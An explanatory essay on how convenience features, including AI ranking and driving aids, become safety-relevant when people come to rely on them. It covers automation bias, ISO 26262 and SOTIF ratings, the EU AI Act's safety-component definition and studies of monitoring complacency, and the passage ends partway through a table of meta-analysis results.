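# How AI features classed as non-safety become safety-relevant through human reliance

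## How a harmless-looking feature can affect safety

Many products contain non-safety features, whose stated purpose is convenience, efficiency, automation or quality. Examples include software that sorts a work queue, drafts a report or fills in a form. A safety function, such as an emergency brake, exists to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Safety engineers usually judge a non-safety feature by asking what happens when it breaks. If a breakdown would only waste time or money, they give the feature the lowest safety class or leave it out of the assessment.

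People change how they work once they have a feature, and some of the things they stop doing may have been protecting them. Judging a feature only by its own failures misses this effect. A feature has indirect safety relevance when it changes risk by changing what people do rather than by acting on the hazard itself.

### A tool that ranks inspections

A hypothetical factory has 200 machines, including a dozen overhead hoists. Technicians inspect every machine once a month. The company buys a tool that reads the maintenance records and ranks the machines by how likely each one is to need work, so that technicians can visit the worn ones first. The safety assessor reasons that a bad ranking would make the inspection rounds less efficient, but technicians would still inspect every machine each month. The assessor therefore puts the tool in the lowest class, which is correct at the time of the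 assessment.

For the first few months, the technicians work through the whole list. They find many faults near the top and almost none near the bottom. In a busy week they leave the last twenty machines for later, and nothing goes wrong. By the end of the year, they check the bottom quarter of the list only when somebody is passing. One of those machines is a hoist, and a bracket on it develops a fatigue crack, as brackets occasionally did before the tool was introduced. Anyone who checked it with a torch would have seen the crack. The bracket gives way under load and injures the worker below.

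The crack is the hazard, the source of possible harm. The monthly inspection was a human safeguard, a task such as watching, checking or taking over that a safety assessment counts on a person to do to prevent harm. The assessor had considered only benign failures of the tool, meaning those whose direct effect is inconvenience, delay or lower efficiency. A wrong ranking would also be a silent failure, one that gives the user no clear sign that something is wrong, because a wrong list looks like a right one. The technicians' habit of skipping the bottom of the list is reliance, which means acting on a feature's output, or on the assumption that the feature is working, without an independent check.

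The company first adopts the feature, and people adjust to it. Their adjustment weakens a human safeguard, so when an ordinary hazard arrives, harm follows. In this case, the assessor called the tool harmless only because of the monthly inspection, but the tool's main effect was to end that inspection.

None of these steps is inevitable. The technicians might have changed only the order of their rounds, or a load sensor on the hoist might have caught what they missed. Cracked brackets are also rare, so years can pass after the safeguard weakens before one appears. During those years the factory's figures look better than before, with fewer hours spent and no accidents.

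Even a manager who looks for this weakening may miss it, because the records may still show that the checks are being done. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf), points out that a user may keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), on which much of this field builds, describes control rooms where operators had to keep a written log so that they would pay attention, and notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a technician can tick the box for the hoist without inspecting it.

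Asking the technicians whether they trust the tool wouldn't reveal much either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes trust, which guides the intention to rely, from reliance itself, which can also come from wanting to save time or reduce workload. A technician on a short shift may skip the bottom of the list even if they think poorly of the software.

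### Wrong, absent, or working as designed

The feature can cause harm when it is wrong. Suppose two repairs are missing from the hoist's records, and the tool ranks it 190th when it belongs in the top ten. The mistake does no harm while the technicians inspect everything, but once they rely on the list, it can keep them from seeing the crack. The risk is greater when nothing shows that the tool has failed. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

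Harm can also follow when the feature stops working. Suppose a server goes down on a Monday and the team gets no ranking. The failure is obvious, and it is benign by the usual test. But nobody keeps the old inspection schedule anymore, the people who knew which hoists carried the heaviest loads have retired, and the newer staff have only worked from the ranking. They miss things that the team would have caught before the company bought the tool. Bainbridge raised a similar worry about operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays and then lose them in an emergency.

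A feature can also affect safety when it works as designed. The tool ranks machines by how likely they are to need work, and hoist brackets rarely do, so the hoist belongs near the bottom. The ranking doesn't include how serious it would be if a bracket broke. Hobbs and Li (2023) explain in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the US military and NASA both define risk by likelihood and severity together. Ranking by likelihood alone is a sensible way to save walking time, but it is a poor basis for deciding which machines go unchecked.

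A similar problem can occur with AI models. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) is about models that, when given one task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise have reported. The person trusting the model is then the least equipped to notice the omission. Loss of human ability can also make a feature safety-relevant. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which covers groups of cooperating AI agents, describes the erosion of human capability as "not a failure mode of the system" but predicts that it will degrade an organisation's resilience over time.

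Cleaner records would help with a wrong ranking, and a backup server would help with a missing one, but neither would help with a hoist that technicians may skip because the tool correctly ranks it near the bottom. A more accurate tool might even increase that danger, since it would give the technicians better reason to skip low-ranked equipment. Hobbs and Li call safety an emergent property of the human-AI team, a characteristic that the parts gain only when they belong to the larger system. If that is right, testing the ranking software by itself cannot establish that the factory is safe.

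### Four routes from reliance to a weaker safeguard

People may watch an automated process less closely once it has run well for a long time. In the factory, they may stop checking whether the tool has loaded this month's records. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

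People may also give advice too much weight. For example, a technician who does visit the low-ranked hoist might see a faint line on the bracket but assume it is scratched paint because the tool rates the machine as sound.

Skill loss, also called deskilling, is a decline in unaided performance after working with automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gathers studies of this decline and adds that some users may never develop the skill. For example, a technician who has only inspected the machines at the top of the list has seen few hoist brackets, whether cracked or intact.

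Finally, the organisation may change its workflows around the feature by cutting inspection hours, dropping a second signature or giving technicians other duties. Even an alert and skilled technician then has no time set aside for the check.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias both involve depending too much on a machine, and writers often treat them as the same thing. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves. A technician who never checks when the tool last updated its records is complacent. A colleague who inspects the hoist, sees rust seeping from a bracket and passes it because the tool ranked it low shows automation bias. The technician never had the evidence, but the colleague had it and discounted it, so inspecting the hoist more often would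 do little to help the colleague.

An omission error is a failure to act because the automation did not prompt action, as when nobody visits the hoist because it is not on today's list. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it, as the colleague who passed the rusting bracket did. Complacency tends to produce omission errors. Automation bias can produce either kind, since a person can also treat the absence of a warning as advice that all is well.

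Published usage is looser than this. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" for over-reliance on AI systems in general, and attributes harms to it ranging from false legal accusations to death. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives the common definition of overreliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating when delegation is undesirable, and lists automation bias and complacency among the proposed explanations. Studies that report "automation bias" may therefore have measured different things.

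The evidence for automation bias is also uneven. Among the experiments collected in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of those nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and had them make judgements in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Experiments that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. These findings are a reason not to assume that professionals will accept whatever a screen shows them. They are less reassuring about technicians who have spent a year finding nothing at the bottom of a list, because that experience has given them a reason to stop looking.

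### Where the idea came from

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She criticized engineers' habit of regarding the human operator as unreliable, automating everything they could, and leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks were watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

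Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one, who makes the process oscillate and cannot tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or a misjudged correction. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to take over quickly doesn't have that time. Because a takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, it also requires more skill than routine control. Monitoring is a problem too, because companies ask the operator to check the work of a system they installed because it could do the job better than the operator.

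Two of her points apply to features that seem harmless. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have, so an assessment in the first years could be too favorable. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The five-page paper argues from earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and it discusses machinery that was already known to be dangerous.

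*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defined four terms that most later work has adopted. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. If cracks are very rare, for example, even a fairly accurate crack detector will mostly go off on sound brackets, and people will learn to ignore it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

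In the factory, skipping the machines at the bottom of the list is misuse. Ignoring the whole list because it keeps sending people to healthy machines would be disuse. The manager's decision to cut inspection hours when the tool arrived was abuse, which Parasuraman and Riley argued can promote both misuse and disuse. On their account, the search for a cause should go beyond the technician who failed to look.

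In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) considered whether findings from cockpits and control rooms apply to workflow software. They read 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and noted that this research mostly concerns sensing and physical control, often in emergencies. They still judged that successful automation of a business process can lead people to rely on the system, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and struggle to react when the technology fails. They derived these propositions from research in other settings, not from measurements taken in offices.

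Because of generative AI, the argument might now apply to more kinds of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the knowledge worker's job as shifting from producing content to checking what the AI produced. The paper also cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, which suggests that some human safeguards are weak even before any feature erodes them.

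### When reliance is reasonable

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells designers in its human-factors design standard to automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance in the task. Read strictly, this rule would exclude many labour-saving features, because their purpose is to let people do less. Relying on a tool that is usually right is often sensible, and refusing to rely on it has drawbacks too.

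*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefits. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made every decision themselves anyway and checking the computer only added to their workload.

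The same holds for the ranking tool. Suppose that before the company bought it, the technicians inspected only 150 of the 200 machines in a typical month and chose the nearest ones. The tool's list might then lead them to more cracked parts than their old habit did, even though they rely on it completely. So people's reliance on a feature does not by itself show a hazard. Reliance becomes dangerous when people have dropped a check that the safety assessment depended on and nothing else would catch the same problems. Even then, total risk may fall if the feature removes more risk elsewhere than losing the check adds.

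## How rules and standards separate safety features from the rest

Safety assessments often rely on how people behave, and car makers account for this formally under ISO 26262. This international standard for functional safety in road vehicles covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Each risk rating depends partly on how well drivers are likely to cope with a malfunction. If drivers later cope less well, a correct rating can become wrong even though nobody has altered the car.

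### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They imagine one function malfunctioning in a driving situation, such as a steering aid pulling to one side on a busy road, and then rate the resulting event on three scales.

Severity is rated S0 for no injuries, S1 for light or moderate injuries, S2 for severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 for life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive. Exposure is the probability that the car will be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability is how likely people are to avoid harm once the event has begun. Events are rated C0 if they are generally controllable, C1 if simply controllable, C2 if normally controllable, and C3 if difficult or impossible to control.

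The three ratings together give the risk class. Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, or ASILs, run from A to D and carry increasingly strict requirements. Below them is QM, short for quality management, which carries no safety requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who are engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, reproduce the lookup table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*:

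| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding up the three digits. A total of six or less gives QM, seven gives ASIL A, eight B, nine C and ten D. One step of controllability therefore counts for as much as one step of severity. Abbaspour and colleagues give typical ratings of ASIL D for unintended airbag deployment, ASIL B for a failed rear-view camera and ASIL A for the loss of both rear lights.

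The class then applies throughout the function's development. Engineers write a safety goal for each hazard, and the detailed requirements inherit the goal's class. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that the class determines how much rigour the developers need. One way to handle software errors, for example, is to run independent software in parallel, which the standard highly recommends at ASIL D, recommends at ASIL C, and neither recommends nor discourages at ASIL A or B. A QM function needs no safety management.

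### When drivers respond less well

Suppose a car maker sells a lane-centring feature to make long drives less tiring, and the feature occasionally lets the car wander towards the next lane. The assessors judge that a collision could cause severe injuries (S2) and that there is a medium probability of the car being in a position where wandering is dangerous (E3). They expect the driver to have both hands on the wheel and to nudge the car back, so they rate the event C1. The digits add up to six, so the feature is QM.

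A year later, many owners have grown used to the feature and look at their phones while it steers. By the time they notice the drift, they can seldom correct it. The event is now C3, the total is eight, and the table gives ASIL B. The software drifts as often as it did when it was assessed, but the maker developed it without any of the safety requirements that its current use calls for.

This happens in more than one row of the table. Nine combinations of severity and exposure give QM when controllability is C1. If controllability worsens to C3, three of the nine move to ASIL A and three to ASIL B. Only the mildest or rarest events stay at QM. The table doesn't show how many real features are in each cell, but it shows that a QM rating often depends on a capable driver.

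Engineers do this analysis in the concept phase, before any customer has driven the car, so a controllability rating is a forecast of how drivers will behave. A comfort feature that leads drivers to look at their phones can make the brake ratings wrong too, because distracted drivers are slower to deal with a braking fault. The team that assessed the brakes has no obvious reason to reopen its ratings when another team adds a comfort feature.

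A careful assessor could anticipate some of this, since ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse. A driver who stops monitoring an automated steering function is arguably misusing it. Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, thought this treatment might be too simple. Automation can also reduce drivers' skill and their ability to respond when they are needed. A driver who loses skill despite following every instruction has not misused the feature, and the feature has not malfunctioned.

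Under ISO 26262, a danger counts as a hazard only if it comes from a malfunction, so the definition leaves out harm that arises when people interact in complex ways with a vehicle that is working properly. Salay and colleagues recommended broadening the definition to include such harm. They pointed to a note in the standard that gives "potential source of harm" as a more general definition. Their paper analyses the standard's text and relies on earlier research for the claim that automation weakens drivers' skills.

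### Safety without a fault

Car engineers have a second standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs when nothing is broken. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from foreseeable misuse and from performance limits, such as a working camera that cannot make out an obstacle in low sun. The screening is stricter than the ASIL table in one respect, because it does not consider exposure. If both severity and controllability are above zero, engineers must assess the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion.

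To set that criterion, companies might, for example, require the new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces, or require its safety benefits to outweigh the risks it adds. They then turn the criterion into targets for simulation and road tests. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres.

They argue that many people in the industry wrongly assume a QM component cannot create a SOTIF hazard. Their example is hands-off driving, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while they remain responsible for supervising the car. Perception software determines whether the car is on one of those roads. In their scenario, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one. The software mistakenly places the car on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car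 computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

The ISO 26262 analysis rated this unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, so QM is the correct class. The event would be ASIL A if the situation were common enough to raise exposure one step to E3, or if controllability worsened one step to C3. The QM class therefore depends partly on drivers' ability to control the event.

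The analysis also justified treating the event as not safety-relevant on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. Abbaspour and colleagues object that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs. Controllability depends on whether the driver would notice the mistake in time, not on who is to blame after a crash. Under SOTIF, the group again rated the scenario S2 and C2. Because both ratings were above zero, the scenario now required an assessment of the remaining risk.

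Their example shows that the same hazard can pass one screening and fail the other. It is weaker evidence of the danger's size, because the group assumed for discussion, rather than measured, that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptance criterion. Their proposed remedies also concern the machine. The software should combine GPS, camera and radar, classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. If the software's confidence falls below 0.80, the car should alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second. None of the nine requirements involves testing whether drivers respond to the alert. At the permitted error rate, someone who uses the feature for an hour a day would encounter a false classification about every ten days, which may be rare enough for a driver to stop expecting one.

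SOTIF can therefore cover wrong outputs caused by the limits of software that has not malfunctioned, and assessors can consider driver inattention under foreseeable misuse. Loss of driving skill is harder to cover, because a feature that steers perfectly for five years has shown no performance limit, and its owner may have used it exactly as the manual advised.

### The EU definition of a safety component

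The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems differently and places most of its duties on those it classes as "high-risk". An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III of the Act separately lists uses of AI that are high-risk whatever product they appear in.

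The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the amended Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function for the product or AI system, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety, or property. The Act already contained both alternatives. The amendment spells out that, for a component to fulfil a safety function, the provider must intend it "to prevent or mitigate risks" to health and safety or property.

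Under a new paragraph, Article 6(1a), AI systems do not qualify as safety components if they are "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of assisting users, optimising performance, making a service efficient, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), such a system still qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety". Unlike the definition in Article 3(14), this exception does not mention property.

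The words "solely" and "non-safety related aspects" limit the exclusion. A system that assists users with a safety-related task is not excluded just because its maker calls it an assistant. But a feature that falls outside the exclusion is a safety component only if it also has a protective purpose or would be dangerous if it failed.

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, but companies do not yet have to apply the high-risk rules. For AI in products, those rules, including the new paragraphs of Article 6, apply from 2 August 2028. For the uses in Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027. Legislators postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

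Under a transitional rule, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a type of high-risk system before the rules apply can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. For other systems, greater reliance does not trigger the requirements, so users could depend on an unchanged product far more heavily in 2030 than they did in 2027 without the company having to meet them.

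### Gas burners and thermostats

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how officials would apply the definition. They predate the amendment and quote the old Article 3(14), but, like the amended text, they already define a safety function by the provider's intended purpose.

One example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software failure could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. Software that only plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component if its failure would cause nothing worse than discomfort or a higher bill.

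The Commission treats smart thermostats in the same way. A thermostat that learns a household's routine to improve comfort and save energy is not normally a safety component. It becomes one if its purpose includes safety, or if its failure could endanger someone rather than just cause discomfort and higher bills. The Commission adds in a footnote that the answer can depend on the product's design and on "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", particularly for children and vulnerable users. A failed heating schedule could be much more dangerous for a frail person living alone than for a healthy family.

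The draft also gives lane assistance as an example. A provider may intend it to improve the driving experience, but it can qualify as a safety component because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. Under ISO 26262, such functions can instead be rated QM. The EU test depends on whether failure endangers people, and unlike a controllability rating, it does not separately account for the likelihood that the driver would correct the error.

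Whether the factory's hoist-inspection tool has a safety function can depend on its stated purpose. The draft lists detecting a need for maintenance or inspection as a possible safety function where failing to do that work may lead to physical harm. Suppose a hoist manufacturer builds the ranking tool into its product. The tool has a safety function if the manufacturer states in its documents that the tool finds worn brackets before they injure anyone, but probably not if it states that the tool shortens inspection rounds, even if the code is identical. In the second case, the tool could still qualify as a safety feature if its failure would be dangerous.

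The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, so the examples could change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

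### Wrong, absent and correct features under the EU test

The EU wording does not fit wrong outputs, outages and normal operation equally well.

Wrong outputs are the easiest case for the draft guidelines to cover, because the guidelines count them, including false negatives, as failures. Under the guidelines, a system may also endanger people by preventing a protective response or by letting a product remain in an unsafe state. If the hoist tool wrongly ranks a cracked hoist as sound and a complacent technician therefore leaves it in service, both descriptions seem to apply.

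It is difficult to decide when to judge whether the feature is a safety component. While technicians still inspect every machine, a wrong ranking only wastes time, and the draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger from a failure. Once the inspections have stopped, the same wrong ranking is clearly dangerous. Whether the feature is a safety component at the outset depends on whether the provider must foresee that change. The footnote on foreseeable conditions of use supports an argument that the provider must. But the main evidence the Commission lists for this test is the system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes and effects, and neither would normally cover how customers' habits change.

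Loss of availability raises the same problem. The draft treats it as a kind of failure, so a feature could count as a safety component because an outage would be dangerous. But an outage is dangerous only if people can no longer do the work without the feature, and a provider that assumes they can will conclude that the outage is harmless.

A feature that works as designed seems to fall outside the definition. If technicians skip a hoist that the tool has correctly ranked near the bottom, or lose the ability to recognise an early crack, the tool has not failed or malfunctioned. Its purpose was efficiency, not safety, so it doesn't qualify on that ground either. The guidelines do include "performance instability or drift" among failures, but this describes a change in the system's performance, and applying it to a change in the system's users would be a stretch.

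The classification matters because the AI Act directly addresses reliance only for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. For other systems, the most relevant duty is the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which requires providers and organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The 2026 amendment softened this duty. Providers and these organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but under the new text nobody has to guarantee any specific level. Training might make a technician warier of a ranking, but it would not restore inspection hours that a manager has cut.

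### The case for a narrow definition

In the recitals, where legislators explain their reasons, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems were safety components. They thought this risked extending the high-risk class further than the Act's risk-based approach justified. An AI system does not gain a safety function just by being part of a regulated product. Without that limit, a company might have to meet the same requirements for a toy's music recommendations as for a system that stops a robot from striking a worker.

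The burden on companies was another reason. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Companies that wrongly classified a convenience feature as high-risk would have faced demanding obligations with little technical guidance on how to meet them.

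The legislators also kept the failure exception. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which summarises the text that members approved, features that only assist users or optimise performance do not automatically face high-risk obligations, provided that their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

There are good reasons not to treat every instance of reliance as a safety matter. Almost every labour-saving feature changes what people do. If a change in behaviour were enough to make something a safety feature, the category could include calendar software at a hospital, and it would no longer help regulators concentrate on the most dangerous systems. Providers also have limited control over their customers. A company that sells a ranking tool, for example, does not decide how many technicians a factory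 employs. These reasons are less persuasive when a feature takes over a task that an existing safety assessment explicitly assumes a person will do, because that condition is much narrower and an assessor can check it.

### What critics fear

In their joint position paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations urged the Parliament to reject the amendments. They called the failure exception important, but argued that the new wording leaves the meaning of "non-safety" open to interpretation. They said companies could present systems that affect workers as optimisation or efficiency tools even where "their operation, failure or malfunctioning" has serious consequences. They argued that the law's scope becomes less predictable the more it depends on how providers describe their products.

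The failure exception answers part of this criticism. A company cannot avoid the rules by calling a gas burner's control software an efficiency tool if a malfunction could fill a kitchen with carbon monoxide. According to the Commission's draft, providers have a high degree of control over a system's stated purpose but less over whether its failure is dangerous. But EDRi and its partners wrote about a system's operation as well as its failure, and the exception does not cover harm from normal operation. Their main concerns were company labels and people's rights, so their paper offers little evidence about users who gradually stop checking.

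They were also worried about machinery, which the amendment moved to a part of the Act where most high-risk rules do not apply directly. They argued that industrial AI could then avoid the high-risk route more easily, especially if companies described it in terms of automation or convenience. But the legislators required the Commission to add corresponding health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will cover AI systems that already count as high-risk, so whether a feature such as the hoist tool comes under them still depends on the definition of a safety component.

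### Schemes that consider influence or reliance

Some classification schemes include a category for software that affects safety through people's decisions. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, sorts software partly by how much control it has over a hazard. The categories range from software that acts autonomously to software with no safety impact. The second-lowest category, "influential" software, produces safety-related information that operators use in making decisions, but preventing an accident does not require them to act on it. Developers combine the software's category with the severity of the possible accident to decide how rigorously to develop and test the software.

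Under this scheme, a display that advises an operator stays in the safety assessment even when a person makes the final decision. But the category has the same weakness as a QM rating, because it assumes that operators have some other way to prevent the accident. If they stop making their other checks and wait for the display to alert them, prevention depends on the software, and assessors would have grounds to move it to a stricter category. A tool whose information seems to concern only efficiency might never be placed in the influential category.

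ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, groups AI by how a system uses it. One usage level covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can indirectly affect one. This level is broader than the EU's test of purpose, since it could include a convenience feature that nobody intended to protect people. It also covers more than the effects of human reliance, because software can affect other software without involving a person. Assessors would still need a way to find out whether the indirect effect exists. The technical report offers only guidance, unlike the AI Act, which imposes legal duties.

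US medical-device law comes closest to making reliance the test. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it. A program that shows a doctor the guideline and patient data behind its advice is therefore more likely to meet this condition than one that shows only a conclusion.

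This condition addresses whether the user has the means to disagree, which the failure tests can miss. But it concerns the reliance that a developer intends. A doctor with six minutes for each patient may never open the explanation and may follow the recommendation every time. That doctor relies primarily on the software, but it can keep its exemption because it was designed for someone who would read the reasons.

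## Why people stop watching automation that seldom fails

People who give a feature a low safety-criticality rating often assume that somebody is paying attention to it. How well people keep watching depends heavily on what else they have to do. Psychologists have studied this in simulators for decades, and crash investigators have had to consider it.

### The 1993 flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

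Parasuraman and colleagues varied the automated routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching malfunctions the routine missed. The researchers described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. An earlier air traffic control simulation had tested for a similar drop in detection and found none.

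The constant group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor, so predictability may matter as well as reliability. People who think they know how a system behaves have less reason to keep checking it.

The experimenters also tested people who had only the monitoring task, and these people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This differs from the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge drew on, in which people lost concentration because very little happened. The 1993 participants could monitor the system well, but they monitored it badly when two other tasks competed for their attention.

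That result is a problem for non-safety features, because companies usually buy them to free people for other work. Suppose the factory tests its ranking tool by asking a technician to spend a morning looking for mistakes in the list. The technician may find nearly all of them, but might find few in an ordinary week, with repairs to finish and a supervisor asking about the schedule.

Ordinary learning may be enough to produce the drop in monitoring. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation built from simple connected units. The simulation reproduced the drop, the difference in monitoring between constant and variable reliability, and the effect of task complexity. It also reproduced the benefit of returning control to the operator from time to time, a remedy found in experiments.

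Job experience doesn't seem to protect people much from complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence and concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which they thought neither training nor instructions could prevent. This is more pessimistic about experts than the survey of explainable-AI experiments described earlier. The two reviews cover different kinds of work, and a pilot monitoring a dial while talking to a controller has less attention to spare than a specialist considering one recommendation.

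Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A technician may look straight at a rusty bracket without noticing the rust, because the tool has ranked the hoist as sound. It is then hard to tell whether the technician discounted the evidence or never noticed it.

### What people learn from a clean record

If a feature fails once in every 1,000 uses, about 74% of users will never have seen it fail after 300 uses each. From their own experience, those users can't tell it apart from a feature that never fails. Checking it has never turned up a failure, and they have seen no consequences from skipping checks.

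Even somebody who knew the true failure rate would have reason to look less often as the feature improved. Let *k* be the cost of one look, in time or in attention taken from other work. Let *λ* be the number of failures per minute, and *c* the damage done for each minute that a failure goes unnoticed. A person who looks every *T* minutes pays *k/T* per minute for looking. Failures go unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so they cost *λcT*/2 per minute. The total is lowest when

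*T* = √(2*k*/*λc*).

If the feature fails once every ten hours, and each minute a failure goes unnoticed is 12 times as bad as making one check, the best interval between checks is ten minutes. If engineers then make failures 100 times rarer, the best interval becomes 100 minutes. The combined burden of checking and unnoticed failures falls by nine-tenths, so the change is an improvement. But the average failure now goes unnoticed for 50 minutes instead of five.

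A safety assessor who assumed a check every ten minutes would therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, though nobody had been lazy or careless. The formula also applies only when damage builds up steadily, so a failure that becomes irreversible after two minutes needs a different calculation.

### More automation and worse breakdowns

Once people notice a failure, they still have to do the work themselves, sometimes with skills they have not used for a long time. In 2014, Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of how the degree of automation affects performance before and after a breakdown, combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees.

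The researchers distinguished four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as more extensive if it covered later stages or acted more independently within a stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive number means the measure rose as automation increased.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
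|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

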